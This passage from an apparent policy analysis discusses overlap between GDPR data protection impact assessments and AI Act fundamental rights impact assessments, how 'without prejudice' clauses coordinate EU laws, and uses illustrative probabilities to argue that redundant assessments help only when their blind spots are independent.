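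Alessandro Mantelero, who led the work on the Catalan template, objects to how Graux and colleagues describe the DPIA and the FRIA. Mantelero argues that the two overlap only when an AI system uses personal data and the deployer is also the controller, and that the law already lets deployers reuse work in that case. Mantelero therefore blames any duplication on poor application of the rules. Mantelero also rejects the study's contrast between the GDPR's contextual approach to risk and the AI Act's fixed categories, because the AI Act's list determines who must carry out a FRIA, and the deployer then assesses the risk in context.

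Mantelero adds that abolishing the FRIA would not abolish the rights it covers. A city that ranked housing applicants unfairly could still lose a discrimination case, and would discover the problem in court instead of during planning, when it is cheaper to fix. This is the most persuasive argument for keeping the duty, though it holds only if a FRIA would have found the problem.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Graux and colleagues concede that the mismatch is not strictly a legal inconsistency, because it comes from two different regulatory logics, and that harmonising the laws could weaken what is distinctive about each. They and Mantelero both recommend joint templates.

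### Coordination and "without prejudice" clauses

Coordinators would keep the duties but have the authorities share evidence and interpret the laws together. Wünschelbaum, who advises Hamburg's data protection authority but writes in a personal capacity, argues for this in *Without Prejudice to What?* The argument starts with the phrase "without prejudice" to the GDPR, which appears in most of the EU's digital laws.

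When two laws conflict, lawyers normally apply the later and more specific one. A "without prejudice" clause prevents the newer law from displacing the GDPR in this way, but it leaves unclear how a company can obey both laws when they apply to the same data.

For example, a rejected applicant might ask an employer to delete the log of how its hiring software scored her. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased, unless the company needs it to comply with a legal obligation. Each law has an exception that depends on what the other requires, so neither settles whether the employer must delete the log.

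Wünschelbaum proposes three steps for such cases. First, the company works out what the other law contributes to the GDPR analysis. That law may create a legal obligation, supply a value judgement for weighing interests, or rule out one of the usual grounds for using data. Second, the company checks whether the rule is clear enough for that purpose. Third, it checks whether the result respects the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For the logs, the AI Act probably creates a legal obligation. The employer would then record only what the Act requires, keep the entry for six months, and delete it.

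This method is practical for a company reading two laws. It helps less when two authorities have already read them differently, and the Omnibus adds new clauses of the same kind. For example, the DSA assessment is the first point of entry "without prejudice" to the AI Office's power to investigate. If the Commission's DSA staff accepted a platform's safeguards for a chatbot and the AI Office later found them inadequate, the clause would preserve both powers but would not settle which view prevails. The risk of such a conflict is smaller here than elsewhere because both teams work for the Commission.

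The Omnibus gives coordinators part of what they want. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can get AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company if necessary. The authorities must also help one another and exchange information. An equality body investigating a lender could therefore read the lender's FRIA.

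For large platforms, the regulation could instead lead to duplicate requests for information. Article 75a(8) allows information that the AI Office collects with its new powers to be used only under the AI Act. A recital adds that authorities may use information from an AI Act case in a DSA case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. These limits protect companies from handing over a document for one purpose and being fined for another. But if the AI Office obtained a damaging internal test of an image editor, the Commission's DSA staff would need the company's consent to use it, or would have to request it again under their own powers.

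### Whether overlap catches more risks

A more general defence of overlap is that a second assessment catches what the first one missed. The political scientist Martin Landau made this case for public administration in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), at a time when reformers regarded duplication as waste. He replied that engineers deliberately build it in so that an aircraft can land safely after one of its controls fails, and that an organisation with overlapping parts can be more reliable than any single part. This works only if the parts don't all fail for the same reason.

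Suppose two assessments each miss 20% of a system's real risks. If the misses are independent, both assessments miss 4% of the risks (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that half of each assessment's misses have a common cause, so both miss the same 10% of the risks. Each also misses another 10% for reasons of its own, and these misses overlap on about 1% of the risks (0.1 × 0.1), which brings the total missed by both to about 11%.

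| Of 100 risks | Independent misses | Half the misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both assessments find | 64 | 71 |
| Only one finds | 32 | 18 |
| Neither finds | 4 | 11 |

One assessment would miss 20 risks. A fully independent second assessment would find 16 of these, but one that shared half of the first's blind spots would find only nine. In the latter case, an organisation would do better with a single assessment that missed 10% of risks, if the money saved by dropping the second could pay for one that good.

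Two assessments can miss the same risk for the same reason when they share data, a template or a decision about scope. A DPIA and a FRIA may both repeat an error rate from the vendor's brochure. Two teams that fill in the same template will both skip any group of people it has no field for. Both teams may also leave out a chatbot because one manager decided that it belongs to another company. The new Article 27(4) makes shared data errors more likely, because a FRIA that links to a section of the DPIA also takes over that section's mistakes.

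Comparing the two documents can hide this problem, because shared omissions make the lists look more complete. If each assessor lists 80 risks and 64 appear on both lists, each has found 80% of the other's risks. If their misses are independent, each has probably found 80% of all risks as well, so there are about 100. With the common cause, the lists share 71 risks, and the same calculation gives a total of 80 × 80 / 71, or about 90. The two lists together contain 89, so the organisation would conclude that it had overlooked one risk when it had overlooked 11.

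The benefit also depends on what the organisation does when the assessments disagree. If they are independent and it acts whenever either finds a risk, it deals with 96 of the 100. If it acts only when both do, it deals with 64, fewer than the 80 it would have handled with one assessment. A company that quotes whichever verdict suits it is in effect acting only when both find a risk. Acting on either assessment has a drawback too, because if each wrongly objects to 10% of harmless features, again independently, the organisation will have to look into 19% of them.

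Scott Sagan set out the wider case against redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about adding guards at nuclear sites. Besides common failures, he described two ways in which backups change people's behaviour. Guards may relax because they expect someone else to notice an intruder, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. People who write assessments could do the same. Suppose two teams rely on each other and each team's miss rate rises from 20% to 35%, with half the misses still from a common cause. Together they would miss 0.175 + 0.175², or 20.6%, slightly more than the 20% that one careful team would miss alone.

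These invented percentages illustrate that the number of assessments matters less than whether the second team collects its own facts. They don't prove that overlapping assessments fail.

### Evidence that would favour each position

The case for fewer assessments would be much stronger with documented examples of a company that could not obey two authorities at once. No such example can involve the AI Act's high-risk duties before December 2027, so for now the best place to look is for conflicts between laws already in force, such as the GDPR and the DSA. Records of the hours spent on each part of a DPIA and a FRIA would also help. If most of the time went into describing the system twice, the new cross-references would already solve much of the problem, and there would be less reason to abolish either assessment.

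Defenders of separate duties need cases in which one assessment found a real risk that the other missed and would probably have missed even if it had been longer. A FRIA that revealed harm to a claimant's children, who appear in no database, would count. If the DPIA team overlooked a risk because it was rushed, that would only show that the team needed more time.

The useful figure for the coordinators is how often one authority corrects another's mistake after seeing its documents. Another useful figure is how often platforms refuse to let the AI Office and the DSA staff share information. The restriction does little harm if platforms usually agree, but if they usually refuse, there will be little joint supervision of AI on platforms in practice.

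A trial that used planted faults to compare combined and separate forms could also measure how many faults two assessments both miss. Distinguishing a joint miss rate of 4% from one of 11% would take about 220 planted faults under each arrangement, and more if some teams were much better than others. That is a lot for one study but manageable for a regulator with access to many deployers. The AI Office already has to write a FRIA questionnaire, and the postponement leaves time to test it with and without the borrowed DPIA passages before deployers have to rely on it.
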